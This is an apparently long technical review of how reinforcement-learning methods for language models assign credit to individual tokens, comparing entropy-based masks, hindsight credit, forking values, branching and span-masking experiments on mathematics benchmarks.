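The within-response mask also left a quarter of AIME 2024 responses without an answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mask removes small but useful updates from the tokens that end the reasoning and state the answer, because a model is usually confident about those tokens. If so, those updates affect performance even though the model can improve without them.

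#### Length and accuracy in the re-tests

Across the four runs, accuracy on both AIME sets increased with response length. This fits the explanation that the successful masks helped by encouraging longer reasoning. But longer responses also meant more training. The run with the released script processed 5.21 billion tokens, compared with 2.87 billion for DAPO.

The extra training alone probably does not explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues continued the DAPO run until it had processed 4.48 billion tokens, and its AIME scores barely changed. Generating more text at test time does not fully explain the gain either. On AIME 2024, taking the most frequent answer from three DAPO responses used about 13,700 tokens per problem and scored 26.4%, while a single response from the model trained with the script used about 8,900 tokens and scored 30.2%. With eight responses per problem, DAPO scored 30.3%.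 The mask may still help by making responses longer, provided that the model learns to use the extra length well.

### Why masking likely tokens did harm

The gains from the entropy mask seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that masking likely tokens was harmful. However, Yang's team trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on Knights and Knaves puzzles with GRPO, while Wang's team trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics with DAPO. The masks also select tokens differently. The entropy mask keeps a likely token from an uncertain position and drops an unlikely one from a confident position. Yang's mask selects by the sampled token's probability, so it drops the likely token and keeps the unlikely one.

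Spillover alone probably doesn't explain the harm on the puzzles. Like the probability mask, the entropy mask stops tokens at confident positions from correcting spillover, yet the larger Qwen3 models improved with it. Spillover may do more damage on the puzzles, or the probability mask may have another problem.

Selecting by the drawn token can push the model toward one option even when the choice doesn't affect success. Suppose two wordings, X and Y, have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and lead to success equally often. The response so far has a 90% chance of success, while the model's average on the problem is 50%, so the average advantage is 0.4 after either wording. Draws of X contribute 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or +0.096, to the expected change in z, the logit of X minus the logit of Y. Draws of Y contribute 0.4 × 0.4 × (−0.6), or −0.096, so the two contributions cancel.

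An entropy mask keeps both wordings or drops both, so their effects still cancel. A probability mask that keeps only Y leaves the −0.096 uncancelled, which makes Y more likely for no good reason. In a response that is going badly, the same mask makes Y less likely instead. This would add error wherever the model's chance of success has moved away from its average on the problem, as it often does partway through a response. The calculation does not show how much of the harm on the puzzles came from this effect. Measuring that would require running both masks on the same model and puzzles.

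## Separating updates by success, failure and uncertainty

An entropy mask selects tokens by the same rule in successful and failed responses, although training makes the selected tokens more likely in successes and less likely in failures. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* treats the two outcomes separately. It defines a token's credit in terms of the outcome, proves the entropy limit mentioned earlier, and reports the results of training a model on four groups of tokens, one group at a time.

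### Credit once the outcome is known

Suppose a response has ended and we look back at one position in it. Let π be the probability that the policy gave to a token there. Now take only the responses that share the text up to that position and earn the same reward, and let h be the share of them that continue with that token. If h is larger than π, the token goes with that outcome more often than the policy's habits alone would predict. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) proposed using this comparison to assign credit, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formula

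credit = 1 − π/h

A token's credit is positive if it makes the outcome more likely, negative if it makes the outcome less likely, and zero if it leaves the probability unchanged.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* uses the ratio h/π instead. By Bayes' rule,

h/π = P(outcome given the token) / P(outcome)

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. For a success, the ratio compares the success rate after the token with the policy's average success rate from the same point. It is the advantage written as a ratio instead of a difference.

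At A in the earlier example, the policy takes X 99% of the time, X always succeeds and Y always fails. Every failure contains Y, so after a failure h is 1 for Y and the ratio is 100. After a success, h is 1 for X and the ratio is 1.01. A rare failure therefore greatly changes our estimate of which action the policy took, while a success hardly changes it.

To measure h in a language model, we would have to sample many continuations after each possible token or train a second model to predict h. GRPO does neither. The paper therefore bounds hindsight credit using token entropy, which takes little compute to calculate.

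### Why entropy limits the average credit

The information a token carries about the reward is the average of ln(h/π) over outcomes and the tokens that lead to each one. It is zero when the token the model draws is independent of the outcome. It cannot exceed the token entropy, H, and the proof of this has four steps.

1. For a single outcome r, the average of ln(h/π) is Σ h ln h − Σ h ln π, where each sum runs over the vocabulary and h is the distribution for that outcome.
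2. Average this over the outcomes, weighting each by its probability. The first sum becomes −H_after, where H_after is the average entropy that remains once we know the outcome.
3. In the second sum, ln π is the same for every outcome, and the average of h over the outcomes is π. The sum with its minus sign therefore becomes −Σ π ln π, which is H.
4. The information is therefore H − H_after. Entropy is never negative, so the information is at most H.

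The two are equal only if the text so far and the outcome together reveal exactly which token the model drew. A is such a case. For the three earlier choices, using the same success rates as before, the values are:

| Choice | Replacement effect Δ | Entropy | Information about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.00125 |
| C | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

A has a ceiling 12 times lower than B's but carries about 45 times as much information.

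The reward's own entropy also limits how much information a token can carry about the reward, because mutual information is symmetric. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, this limit is at most ln 2, or 0.693. The most uncertain fifth of tokens in Wang and colleagues' study had an entropy of at least 0.672. Ranking those tokens by entropy therefore adds almost nothing, since nearly all of them have about the highest upper limit on credit that any token can have.

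The ceiling applies to credit under the policy's own choices, not to the effect of changing or removing a token. As the probability of X at A approaches 1, the information falls to zero, but Δ remains 1. Likewise, the courier's routine conversion has no entropy, but she would be late without it.

The ceiling does not apply to each outcome separately either. After a failure at A, the average of ln(h/π) is 4.6, about 82 times the entropy H. The limit for a single outcome is H divided by that outcome's probability, so it is loose when the outcome is rare.

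### Training on four groups of tokens

The researchers tested these ideas on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They split its tokens into four sets by whether the response succeeded and whether the entropy at the token's position was above or below the average for the group of responses. Roughly a quarter of tokens counted as high-entropy. Each training run used the gradients from only one set. The runs lasted 120 steps, with eight responses to each problem, and the researchers averaged two runs for each set.

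The tests on AIME 2024 used two measures. Avg@32 is a model's average accuracy over 32 responses to each problem, and Pass@32 is the share of problems it solves at least once in 32 attempts.

Training on the low-entropy tokens of successful responses took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same Avg@32 as training on the high-entropy tokens, and it trailed by 12% on Pass@32. Since the runs had only 120 steps, the high-entropy run must have reached that accuracy within about 22 steps. Low-entropy training also made the policy's overall entropy collapse. With 256 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

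When training used only failed responses, updating on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times faster than updating on low-entropy tokens and reached a higher Avg@32. With many attempts per problem, it performed nearly as well as ordinary GRPO, although it never reinforced a correct answer.

The paper presents these results as support for the entropy ceiling. They are consistent with it, but they could also arise simply because scores at low-entropy positions are small on average, whether or not the tokens matter. An optimiser such as Adam would partly offset this difference because it enlarges an update made up only of small gradients. A run that rescaled the four groups' gradients to the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

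The policy-gradient calculation may also explain why low-entropy training worked less well on successful responses than on failed ones. The rare failure supplies 99% of A's expected credit, so training on confident positions in successful responses discards nearly all of that credit, while training on those positions in failed responses keeps it. In a real model, most tokens at confident positions in failed responses are probably harmless, so the useful corrections would be mixed with a lot of noise. The experiment did not test this explanation.

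### A small change to the advantage

The same paper proposes a training method, Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO), which strengthens updates at uncertain positions and weakens them at confident ones. It measures how many standard deviations a position's entropy lies above or below the group's average, and limits this number to half the size of the advantage. It then adds a fifth of the result to the size of the advantage, without changing its sign.

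Despite its name, HAPO does not estimate h. It also changes very little, since a fifth of a half is a tenth. A token with an advantage of 1.73 ends up with a value between about 1.56 and 1.90. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-8k |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.8% | 53.9% |
| DAPO | 47.2% | 55.1% |
| Top-fifth entropy mask | 47.9% | 53.7% |
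| HAPO | 48.6% | 57.0% |

HAPO used DAPO's higher clipping limit, so DAPO is a fairer comparison than GRPO, and the gains over it were 1.4 and 1.9 points.

The researchers also switched off HAPO's adjustment for one group of tokens at a time on the larger model. The average fell to 47.2% with the adjustment off for uncertain tokens in failures, 47.4% for uncertain tokens in successes, 47.7% for confident tokens in failures and 48.1% for confident tokens in successes. This order agrees with the four-part experiment, but the differences are small. Varying the adjustment's strength from half the default to five times the default moved the average between 47.1% and 48.6%, with no steady trend, so differences of a point may reflect chance.

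### Uncertainty after an error

HAPO penalises a failed response most where the model was uncertain, which makes sense only if those positions caused the failure. To find where the uncertainty appears, Xie, You and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, sampled eight responses from Qwen3-8B-Base to each of 60 AIME problems and paired correct with incorrect responses to the same problem. Two language models proposed where the first real error occurred in each incorrect response, and a person checked the location.

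Entropy was similar in the correct and incorrect responses before the error. Afterwards it rose in the incorrect responses and stayed fairly stable in the correct ones. A rule that penalises uncertain tokens would therefore apply much of its penalty to text after the error. The sample is small, however. Only eight problems had usable responses of both kinds, and the 91 pairs came from 64 responses.

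Penalties after the error do not necessarily push the policy in a wrong direction. If a response will fail whatever the model writes next, every possible next token receives the same negative advantage. The updates then cancel on average, as they do at C, and leave only noise, which HAPO slightly amplifies. If the model can still recover, the tokens after the error include decisions that can affect the outcome, such as whether to check the work. High entropy after an error therefore does not show that the later tokens are irrelevant.

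Xie and colleagues propose the opposite rule for failures. Their method, Asymmetric Credit Policy Optimization (ACPO), measures uncertainty at each position as δ, one minus the probability of the most likely token. It multiplies the update by about 3δ when the advantage is positive and by about 3(1 − δ) otherwise. Like HAPO, it gives more weight to uncertain positions in successes, but it penalises confident positions most in failures.

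With this change, A, the confident choice that decides the outcome, receives more credit than B, the uncertain choice that hardly matters. ACPO multiplies the credit from A's rare failure by 2.97 and from both outcomes at B by about 1.5, so A's expected credit rises from 0.0099 to about 0.029 and B's from 0.0125 to about 0.019. HAPO can only widen B's original lead, since it weakens updates at confident positions.

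ACPO builds on SAPO, a relative of GRPO that replaces the hard clipping limits with gradual ones. On five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, ACPO averaged 35.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 31.5% for SAPO and 29.8% for the top-fifth entropy mask. On Qwen3-8B-Base the three averages were 36.4%, 33.5% and 31.0%.

But an ablation casts doubt on whether the new division of credit caused these gains. ACPO also sends gradients through most of its weights, instead of treating them as fixed numbers. When Xie and colleagues fixed the weights at δ and 1 − δ, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 27.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.1% for SAPO and 34.3% for full ACPO. Moving penalties to confident tokens was therefore not enough to improve the model. By their derivation, the full and fixed versions divide credit in nearly the same way on a fresh batch, apart from an overall factor of about three.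 The seven-point gap between them must therefore come from that factor, from later steps on the same batch, or from chance.

### More entropy in failed responses

If uncertainty often follows an error, failed responses should be more uncertain overall. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested this in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* with six training methods on Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Failed responses had higher average token entropy than successful ones in all 12 combinations of method and model size.

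Hard problems could produce this result by making a model both less certain and less accurate. So Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on problems with at least eight successes and eight failures, which left 40 to 57 problems per model. Failed responses still had higher entropy in all 12 cases, and the 95% confidence interval excluded equal entropy in ten of them. Differences between problems therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. However, the study used one training run per method, and entropy averaged over a response does not show whether the uncertainty came before or after the mistake.

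HAPO's comparison with the group's average entropy therefore has the same imbalance as a batch-wide entropy threshold, and strengthens updates over a larger share of the text in failed responses than in successful ones. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* also finds more high-entropy tokens in failures and treats this as support for the ceiling. But the entropy at a position is fixed before the model draws a token there, so a link between entropy and failure could mean only that the model was already likely to fail. The paper acknowledges that this link does not measure how much information the drawn token carries.

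Averaging successful and failed responses together makes changes in overall entropy hard to interpret. Suppose average entropy is 0.3 in successful responses and 0.6 in failed ones. If the success rate rises from 25% to 75%, overall entropy falls from 0.525 to 0.375, even though the average within each group has not changed.

Yu and colleagues found that overall entropy did not rank the training methods by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH500 with its single most likely answers, compared with 71.8% after GRPO. The gap was wider when the models had 64 attempts at each problem, with 89.6% solved after GTPO and 93.0% after GRPO. In the four-part experiment, training on confident tokens in successes also did most harm when the model had many attempts.

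### The same entropy at different positions

Replacing tokens with similar entropy can also have very different effects on accuracy, depending on their position in the response. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* reports that in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, average entropy was high at the beginning of responses, lower in the middle and high again at the end. The researchers replaced uncertain tokens with the most likely alternative and sampled 32 continuations from both the original and the replacement. Replacing early tokens changed accuracy considerably, while replacing late ones changed it very little.

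When the researchers added a bonus to the size of the advantage for either early or late tokens, the late bonus led to higher accuracy than the early bonus or no bonus. If tokens with large replacement effects were the best ones to train on, the early bonus should have helped most. The late bonus may have helped more because responses were longer, averaging 1,146 tokens compared with 904 for the early bonus. A longer solution gives the model more room to work through the problem, even if changing any single late token would rarely change the answer.

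A smaller late bonus, applied for 100 steps after accuracy had levelled off, raised the average over four mathematics benchmarks from 44.2% to 45.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 53.7% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The same mismatch appeared between whole responses. Perplexity measures how unlikely a response is under the model, averaged over its tokens. Replacing uncertain tokens changed accuracy less in low-perplexity responses than in high-perplexity ones, yet giving low-perplexity responses more weight in training raised the models' average scores to 46.0% and 54.2%. Any visible effect is surprising, because the weight changed by only 1% for each standard deviation of log perplexity. Comparing the two directions is more informative. When training favoured high-perplexity responses, entropy rose sharply and about 7% of the model's test responses had faults such as garbled text or missing answers,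 compared with about 3% when it favoured low-perplexity ones.

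## Measuring a token's effect by trying its alternatives

Entropy shows where a model might have written something else, but not whether that would have changed the result. Researchers measure the replacement effect directly by inserting different tokens at the same point and letting the model finish many times after each. They call this branching or resampling.

Branching takes many continuations because estimates of success rates are noisy. If the true rate is near one half, 30 continuations give an estimate with a standard error of 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 13. At B in the earlier example, the uncertain choice with an effect of 5 points, we would need about 800 continuations of each option to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the effect. Measuring every token would mean repeating this at each position, and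 a single response can contain thousands of them.

### Forks in a single response

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took responses by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and at each token tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%. They completed the response 30 times from each alternative, which took about a million tokens per response. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers as the response progressed. They found at least one change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 27% of responses to grade-school mathematics problems, and none of the responses to a simple coin-flip puzzle.

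Some forks are easy to understand, such as one question where the correct answer was the most likely outcome until the model named the wrong actress in its first step. Other forks are surprising. In one mathematics problem, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by". The correct answer was 21, so the choice of token mainly changed which wrong answer the model gave. A token can therefore change the model's answer while having little replacement effect on success.

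The 5% threshold leaves out saturated choices, because no alternative qualifies when the model gives one token more than 95% of the probability. The untested positions include A, the confident choice that decides the outcome, and more than half of the positions that Wang and colleagues recorded in Qwen3-8B.

Small forks are also hard to tell from noise with only 30 continuations. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 on two of those questions. With more continuations, most of the fluctuation disappeared, and the distribution of answers became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The remaining error shrank with the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise would. So sampling too few continuations makes a model look more sensitive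 to individual tokens than it is.

Skipping positions saves money but can miss the forks. With 30 continuations, branching at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks.

### Where a wrong answer becomes unavoidable

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) used branching to find where a solution goes wrong. They took 200 wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Llama-3-8B and sampled 64 continuations after every token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeded, provided the success rate stayed below 5% at every later token. All but one of the solutions had such a token.

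That count is unsurprising, since a wrong solution's success rate must reach zero by the time it ends. The replacement test is more informative. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, blocking the critical token and letting the model draw a different one raised the success rate from zero to about 30%. With 64 attempts, the model solved more than 90% of the problems. A single token can therefore have a replacement effect of about 0.3, although these tokens were selected because the success rate after them was zero. The paper doesn't compare them with randomly chosen tokens. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which uses a different method to find critical tokens, replacing them improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

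In 65% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 87% of the solutions to harder ones, the critical token was not the error that human annotators marked. On the harder problems, it came before the marked error in 56 solutions and after it in 31. The critical token can come after the error because the model can still recover from some errors.

Some critical tokens may come before the actual mistake because the model was already very likely to make it. Suppose the model will choose the wrong formula with probability 0.99. Its success rate is about 1% before it writes the formula, so the test will usually place the critical token at an earlier choice that led the model there. Branching on the model's own continuations finds the point where failure becomes likely, which may be well before the step that causes it.

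### Branching during training

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used branching to assign credit during training. It replaced PPO's value network with sampled continuations. Each reasoning step's advantage is the change in the continuations' success rate from before the step to after it, much as Singh and colleagues scored each segment in their experiment. VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, and it matched the best accuracy of the methods it was compared with in as little as a third of the training time. PPO's value networks ranked alternative steps barely better than chance.

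This seems to conflict with that experiment, in which finer credit did much worse than plain GRPO with the same token budget. But Kazemnejad's team measured time rather than tokens, and used different models and training settings. Whether the extra continuations are worth generating probably depends on the setting.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also report that most steps barely changed the chance of success. Such steps can still be important. At A, the right option has an advantage of only 0.01, even though the wrong one always leads to failure.

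### The forking value

Branching gives a success rate for each possible next token. Zhao and colleagues, whose tests of the entropy mask appeared earlier, combine these rates into one number per position. The forking value is the variance of the success probability over the policy's own next-token choices:

forking value = Σ π(a) × [Q(a) − V]²

Here π(a) is the probability of token a, Q(a) is the chance of success after it, and V is the average of Q(a) under the policy. The advantage of token a is Q(a) − V, so the forking value is the average squared advantage.

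With two options, X has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ and Y has an advantage of −pΔ. Squaring these and weighting them by p and 1 − p gives

p(1 − p)Δ²

The forking value is the expected gradient, p(1 − p)Δ, multiplied by the replacement effect Δ, which gives p(1 − p)Δ². At A it is 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099, and at B it is 0.25 × 0.0025 = 0.000625. A's forking value is therefore about 16 times B's, although B has the larger expected gradient.

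The forking value is also the rate at which the success rate would rise if training used the natural gradient at that position. Under that gradient, z rises at the rate Δ, and each unit of z raises the success rate by p(1 − p)Δ. Multiplying the two gives the forking value, p(1 − p)Δ².

### Why the values add up to the variance of the reward

Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected forking values along a response add up to the variance of the reward. They prove this by tracking the chance of success as the model writes.

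A token's advantage is how much it changes the chance that the response succeeds. After the last token, this chance equals the reward R, which is 1 if the response succeeded and 0 if it failed. The advantages of all the tokens therefore add up to R − V₁, where V₁ is the chance of success before the first token.

Given the text so far, the average change at the next token is zero, because the current chance of success is already an average over everything the model might write next. Changes at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their average squares. The average squared change at a position is its forking value. Since the reward is either 0 or 1, this gives

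sum of expected forking values = V₁(1 − V₁)

If the model solves a problem three times in four, for example, the total is 0.1875, however long the responses are.

The total reward variance can come from one position or from many. If a response contains only A, the variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, all of it from A. If a response contains B and the rest of the outcome depends on later choices, the variance is 0.25. B contributes 0.000625 (0.25% of the total), and the later choices contribute the rest.

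The sum also shows a limitation of the forking value as a measure of importance. If a model always solves a problem, every position in its solutions has a forking value of zero, even in steps the model needs to reach the answer.

The same reasoning gives the average advantage of a token once we know the outcome. In responses that share the text so far and succeed, the tokens at the next position have an average advantage of

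forking value / V

In responses that fail, the average is

−forking value / (1 − V)

At A these are 0.0099/0.99 = 0.01 and −0.0099/0.01 = −0.99, which match the advantages in the worked example. So a method that has only one advantage per response can, in principle, use the forking value to estimate how much of that advantage to assign to each position.

### Fork probability and fork consequence

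The variance of a quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. For two draws of the next token, the difference is zero whenever the tokens are the same. Zhao and colleagues use this to split the forking value into two factors:

forking value = fork probability × fork consequence

The fork probability is the chance that the two tokens differ. The fork consequence is half the average squared difference in success between them, given that they differ. For the three earlier choices the numbers are:

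| Choice | Fork probability | Fork consequence | Forking value | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0198 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.00125 | 0.000625 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fork probability is one minus the sum of squared probabilities, which equals the average squared length of the score at the logits, as shown in the worked example. The forking value is therefore that average times the fork consequence. Squared update size would be an accurate guide to forking value if the fork consequence were the same at every position, but a very poor one if it varied as much as it does between A and C.

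The model already computes the fork probability when it predicts a token, so measuring it requires no extra computation. Measuring the fork consequence requires branching. Success probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the fork consequence cannot exceed 0.5 and the forking value is at most half the fork probability. A reaches that limit. A saturated choice has a small fork probability, so its forking value must also be small, however large its replacement effect is.

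### What branching found in Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhao and colleagues measured both factors in Qwen3-8B-Base before any reinforcement learning. They ranked the tokens in each response from most to least uncertain and picked 24 positions from each of 294 correct and 672 wrong responses. At each position, they completed the response eight times from the token the model had written and eight times from each of its three most likely alternatives.

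Success rates estimated from eight completions are so noisy that the four tokens would appear to differ even if they were equally good. The researchers used an estimator that removes this bias on average, but it sometimes gives a negative variance.

In correct responses, the most uncertain 10% of tokens accounted for half of the forking value, and the most uncertain 20% accounted for 68%. In wrong responses, the most uncertain 20% accounted for 63%. These are shares of the estimated totals, which were too high, at 2.4 times the reward variance for correct responses and 3.0 times for wrong ones. This may be because the four tokens covered only about half to two thirds of the probability at the most uncertain positions.

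Most of the decline came from the fork probability, which roughly halved with every 11% of the ranking in correct responses and every 16% in wrong ones. A second experiment measured the fork consequence more precisely on 400 correct and 400 wrong responses. It branched on up to six likely tokens and two drawn from the rest of the distribution, and generated 48 continuations from each. It took 3.58 million continuations and almost 3 billion tokens.

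Fork consequences are hard to interpret because each is half of a squared difference. Doubling one and taking the square root gives a typical difference in success between two different draws, which the table shows in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Position in the entropy ranking | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 14 (12 to 16) | 6 (5 to 8) |
| 0.5% to 2.5% | 8 (7 to 10) | 4 (3 to 5) |
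| 2.5% to 20% | 6 (5 to 6) | 2 (2 to 3) |
| Beyond 20% | 9 (6 to 12) | 2 (0 to 2) |

In correct responses, the fork consequence was about six times as large for the top 0.25% of tokens by entropy (about two per response) as for those between 2.5% and 20%. Within that lower range it was roughly flat, so entropy rank there gives a fair idea of the forking value on average, though individual positions can still differ as much as B and C do.

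### The confident tokens

Beyond the top 20%, the estimates are too noisy to show a trend. In correct responses, the fork consequence of these tokens could be equal to that of the tokens ranked just above them, or about five times as large. The point estimate comes mainly from tokens between 30% and 60% in the ranking. Within any group, it weights each position in proportion to its fork probability, so a position where the model gives one token a probability of 0.9999 hardly affects it.

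The consequences of confident tokens therefore remain unmeasured. Their forking values are small because their fork probabilities are small. But A would also have a small forking value, even though its replacement effect is the largest possible.

Measuring those effects directly would require inserting alternatives that the model almost never writes and weighting them as heavily as the usual token. This takes no more compute per alternative than branching anywhere else, but choosing the alternatives is harder. Most tokens inserted into the middle of a formula produce nonsense, so comparing against them would make nearly every confident token look decisive, while comparing against a synonym would make it look irrelevant. The policy's own probabilities supply a natural set of alternatives at uncertain positions but almost none at saturated ones.

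### From the forking value to a token weight

Zhao and colleagues turned these measurements into a training method, CreditFilter, which needs no branching during training. It assumes that the fork consequence is the same at every position and weights tokens by how the fork probability falls along the ranking:

weight = 2^(−q/λ)

Here q is the token's position in its response's entropy ranking, from 0 for the most uncertain token to 1 for the least. The width λ is 0.10 in correct responses and 0.14 in wrong ones. In a correct response, a token a tenth of the way down the ranking gets half the weight of the top token, and one a fifth of the way down gets a quarter. No token in a correct response gets a weight below 0.1, so even the least uncertain tokens get a small update.

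The researchers have a second reason for ranking tokens within each response, based on the sum of forking values. They treat credit as a fixed total to divide among the response's tokens. However, the proof shows only that the average total over all responses to a prompt is fixed, so it motivates this choice but doesn't require it.

CreditFilter also has the two safeguards mentioned earlier. It makes positive updates smaller on problems that the model mostly solves (damping), and it returns to equal weights when entropy is high, since many uncertain tokens may then be interchangeable wordings.

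Zhao and colleagues compared CreditFilter with DAPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, with the training problems in three different orders. The table shows CreditFilter's lead in percentage points.

| Order of problems | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4.6 | +9.4 | +10.0 |
| Second | −2.7 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Third | +21.2 | +19.7 | +14.8 |
| Average | +7.7 | +10.5 | +9.1 |

Much of CreditFilter's average leads comes from the third order, in which DAPO did unusually badly. Without that order, the average leads would be about 1, 6 and 6 points. CreditFilter's worst run beat DAPO's best on both AIME sets, so an advantage there is likely, but three runs are too few to establish its size.

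### Random and reversed rankings

To find out which part of CreditFilter mattered, the researchers changed one component at a time, with the first order of problems and one run per version:

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | 87.6% | 33.8% | 27.7% |
| Equal weights on the top fifth, zero on the rest | 85.4% | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Random ranking | 84.9% | 25.5% | 21.7% |
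| Ranking across the whole batch | 82.6% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| Twice the width | 72.2% | 21.8% | 19.0% |
| Damping with equal weights | 71.3% | 16.8% | 13.8% |
| Reversed ranking | 69.4% | 17.6% | 11.9% |
| DAPO | 83.0% | 24.4% | 17.7% |

The random ranking is the best control because it keeps the same set of weights in each response but assigns them without regard to entropy. It beat DAPO by 1 to 4 points, and CreditFilter beat it by 3 to 8, so most of CreditFilter's gain in this comparison came from favouring uncertain tokens. The reversed ranking, which favoured the most confident tokens, did much worse than either. This is weak evidence about the importance of those tokens because the run's entropy collapsed, and the lost exploration could have lowered its scores even if the tokens are essential to the answer.

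Single runs also vary a lot. The random ranking and damping with equal weights differ only in whether tokens get random weights, which favour no particular kind of token, yet the random version scored almost 14 points higher on MATH500. Either random weights help for an unknown reason, or chance alone can produce gaps of that size, which would fit the wide spread between DAPO's own runs.

A closer match to the measured forking values did not reliably bring higher accuracy. Zhao and colleagues score each set of weights by how closely it follows the forking values along the ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. In correct responses, CreditFilter scores 0.61, the version with twice the width 0.57, and equal weights on the top fifth 0.40. In wrong responses, the doubled width and the top fifth score about the same, at 0.48 and 0.51, but the doubled width did far worse in training.

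Across the three orders of problems, the top fifth was also slightly ahead of CreditFilter on both AIME sets but 4 points behind on MATH500. The smooth weights had a practical advantage, since the model trained with them wrote 17% to 28% fewer tokens at test time and left fewer problems unanswered. But these comparisons give little reason to think the details of the forking value explain any gains beyond those from concentrating on uncertain tokens within each response.

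Longer responses also complicate the comparison with DAPO. In the first order of problems, CreditFilter processed 2.1 times as many training tokens as DAPO over the same number of steps. With about 4.2 billion training tokens each, CreditFilter still led by about 2 points on MATH500 and 4 to 5 on the AIME sets, so the extra tokens explain only part of its lead.

All the training runs used one base model and one set of problems. In seven other models, fork probability also fell roughly exponentially along the ranking, but the width varied from 0.071 to 0.267, so other models would need their own settings. The width also changed during training, and by step 300 of the CreditFilter run it had halved in correct responses and doubled in wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that adjusts to these changes, and it scored 3 points higher on AIME 2024 in a single run. But they measured the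 fork consequence only in untrained base models and a few that had finished training, so nobody knows whether the consequence stays flat as CreditFilter's updates change which choices remain uncertain.

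## Measuring a step's effect by removing it

Branching compares tokens that the model might have written, so it reveals little about a step that the model almost always takes. If a model converts miles to kilometres 9,999 times in 10,000, we would need about 10,000 samples to see one solution without the conversion. To measure what such a step contributes, researchers have to intervene by masking it with a placeholder, deleting it, or forcing a different token into its place. The result then doesn't depend on how often the model takes the step.

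### Masking parts of a solution

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, the workshop presentation of *Beyond Uniform Credit*, used masking to assign credit during training. Their method has four steps:

1. A pattern-matching program picks out up to ten spans in each response, such as an equation or a sentence.
2. It replaces one span at a time with padding tokens, which normally only fill unused space in a batch. The rest of the response stays the same.
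3. The model computes the log-probability of the response's final answer with and without the span. The fall is the span's importance.
4. The program rescales the importance scores within each response to weights between 0.5 and 4, and multiplies each token's advantage by its span's weight.

The final answer in step 3 is the one the response gave, even if it was wrong. So in a failed response, the spans that led to the wrong answer get the largest penalties.

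The researchers trained three small models with DAPO on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and ran each version three times. In one control they assigned the weights at random, and in another they inverted them so that the least important spans got the most credit.

| Model | DAPO | Importance weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
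| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The gains over DAPO were about one point, and only the gain on Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. But importance weights ranked first and inverted weights last on all three models, so the scores probably contain some useful information. Masking added 32% to 74% to the training time, but the models still reached DAPO's final accuracy sooner, after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps.

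### Calculations and filler

Khandoga and colleagues also examined what 13,737 spans contained. Chains of calculation, with several equals signs in a row, appeared in 28.3% of the most important spans and 2.5% of the least important ones. Phrases that set up an equation, such as "let x denote", appeared in 3.7% of the most important spans and 10.1% of the least important ones. Length may explain part of this difference, since longer spans had larger effects and calculation chains are usually long. Masking made the answer more likely for 3.5% of spans, typically step headings and restatements of the problem.

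One solution shows that calculations don't always score higher than filler. The problem asks how many of 36 dishes a man can eat if he avoids mango. The calculation of how many dishes contain fresh mango scored 806, the highest in the solution. An opening line about breaking down the problem scored 387, while the final subtraction, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, scored only 102, the lowest. (A fall of 806 in log-probability is implausibly large for a two-digit answer, so the scores are useful only for comparison.)

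Khandoga and colleagues say the subtraction scored low because it is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. But the next line of the solution repeats the 28, so the model could copy the answer from there when the subtraction was masked.

They did not report how confident the model was when it wrote each span. It was probably confident when it wrote the calculations, because Wang and colleagues found that parts of formulas usually have low entropy. If so, many of the most important spans were saturated choices like A, the confident choice that decides the outcome.

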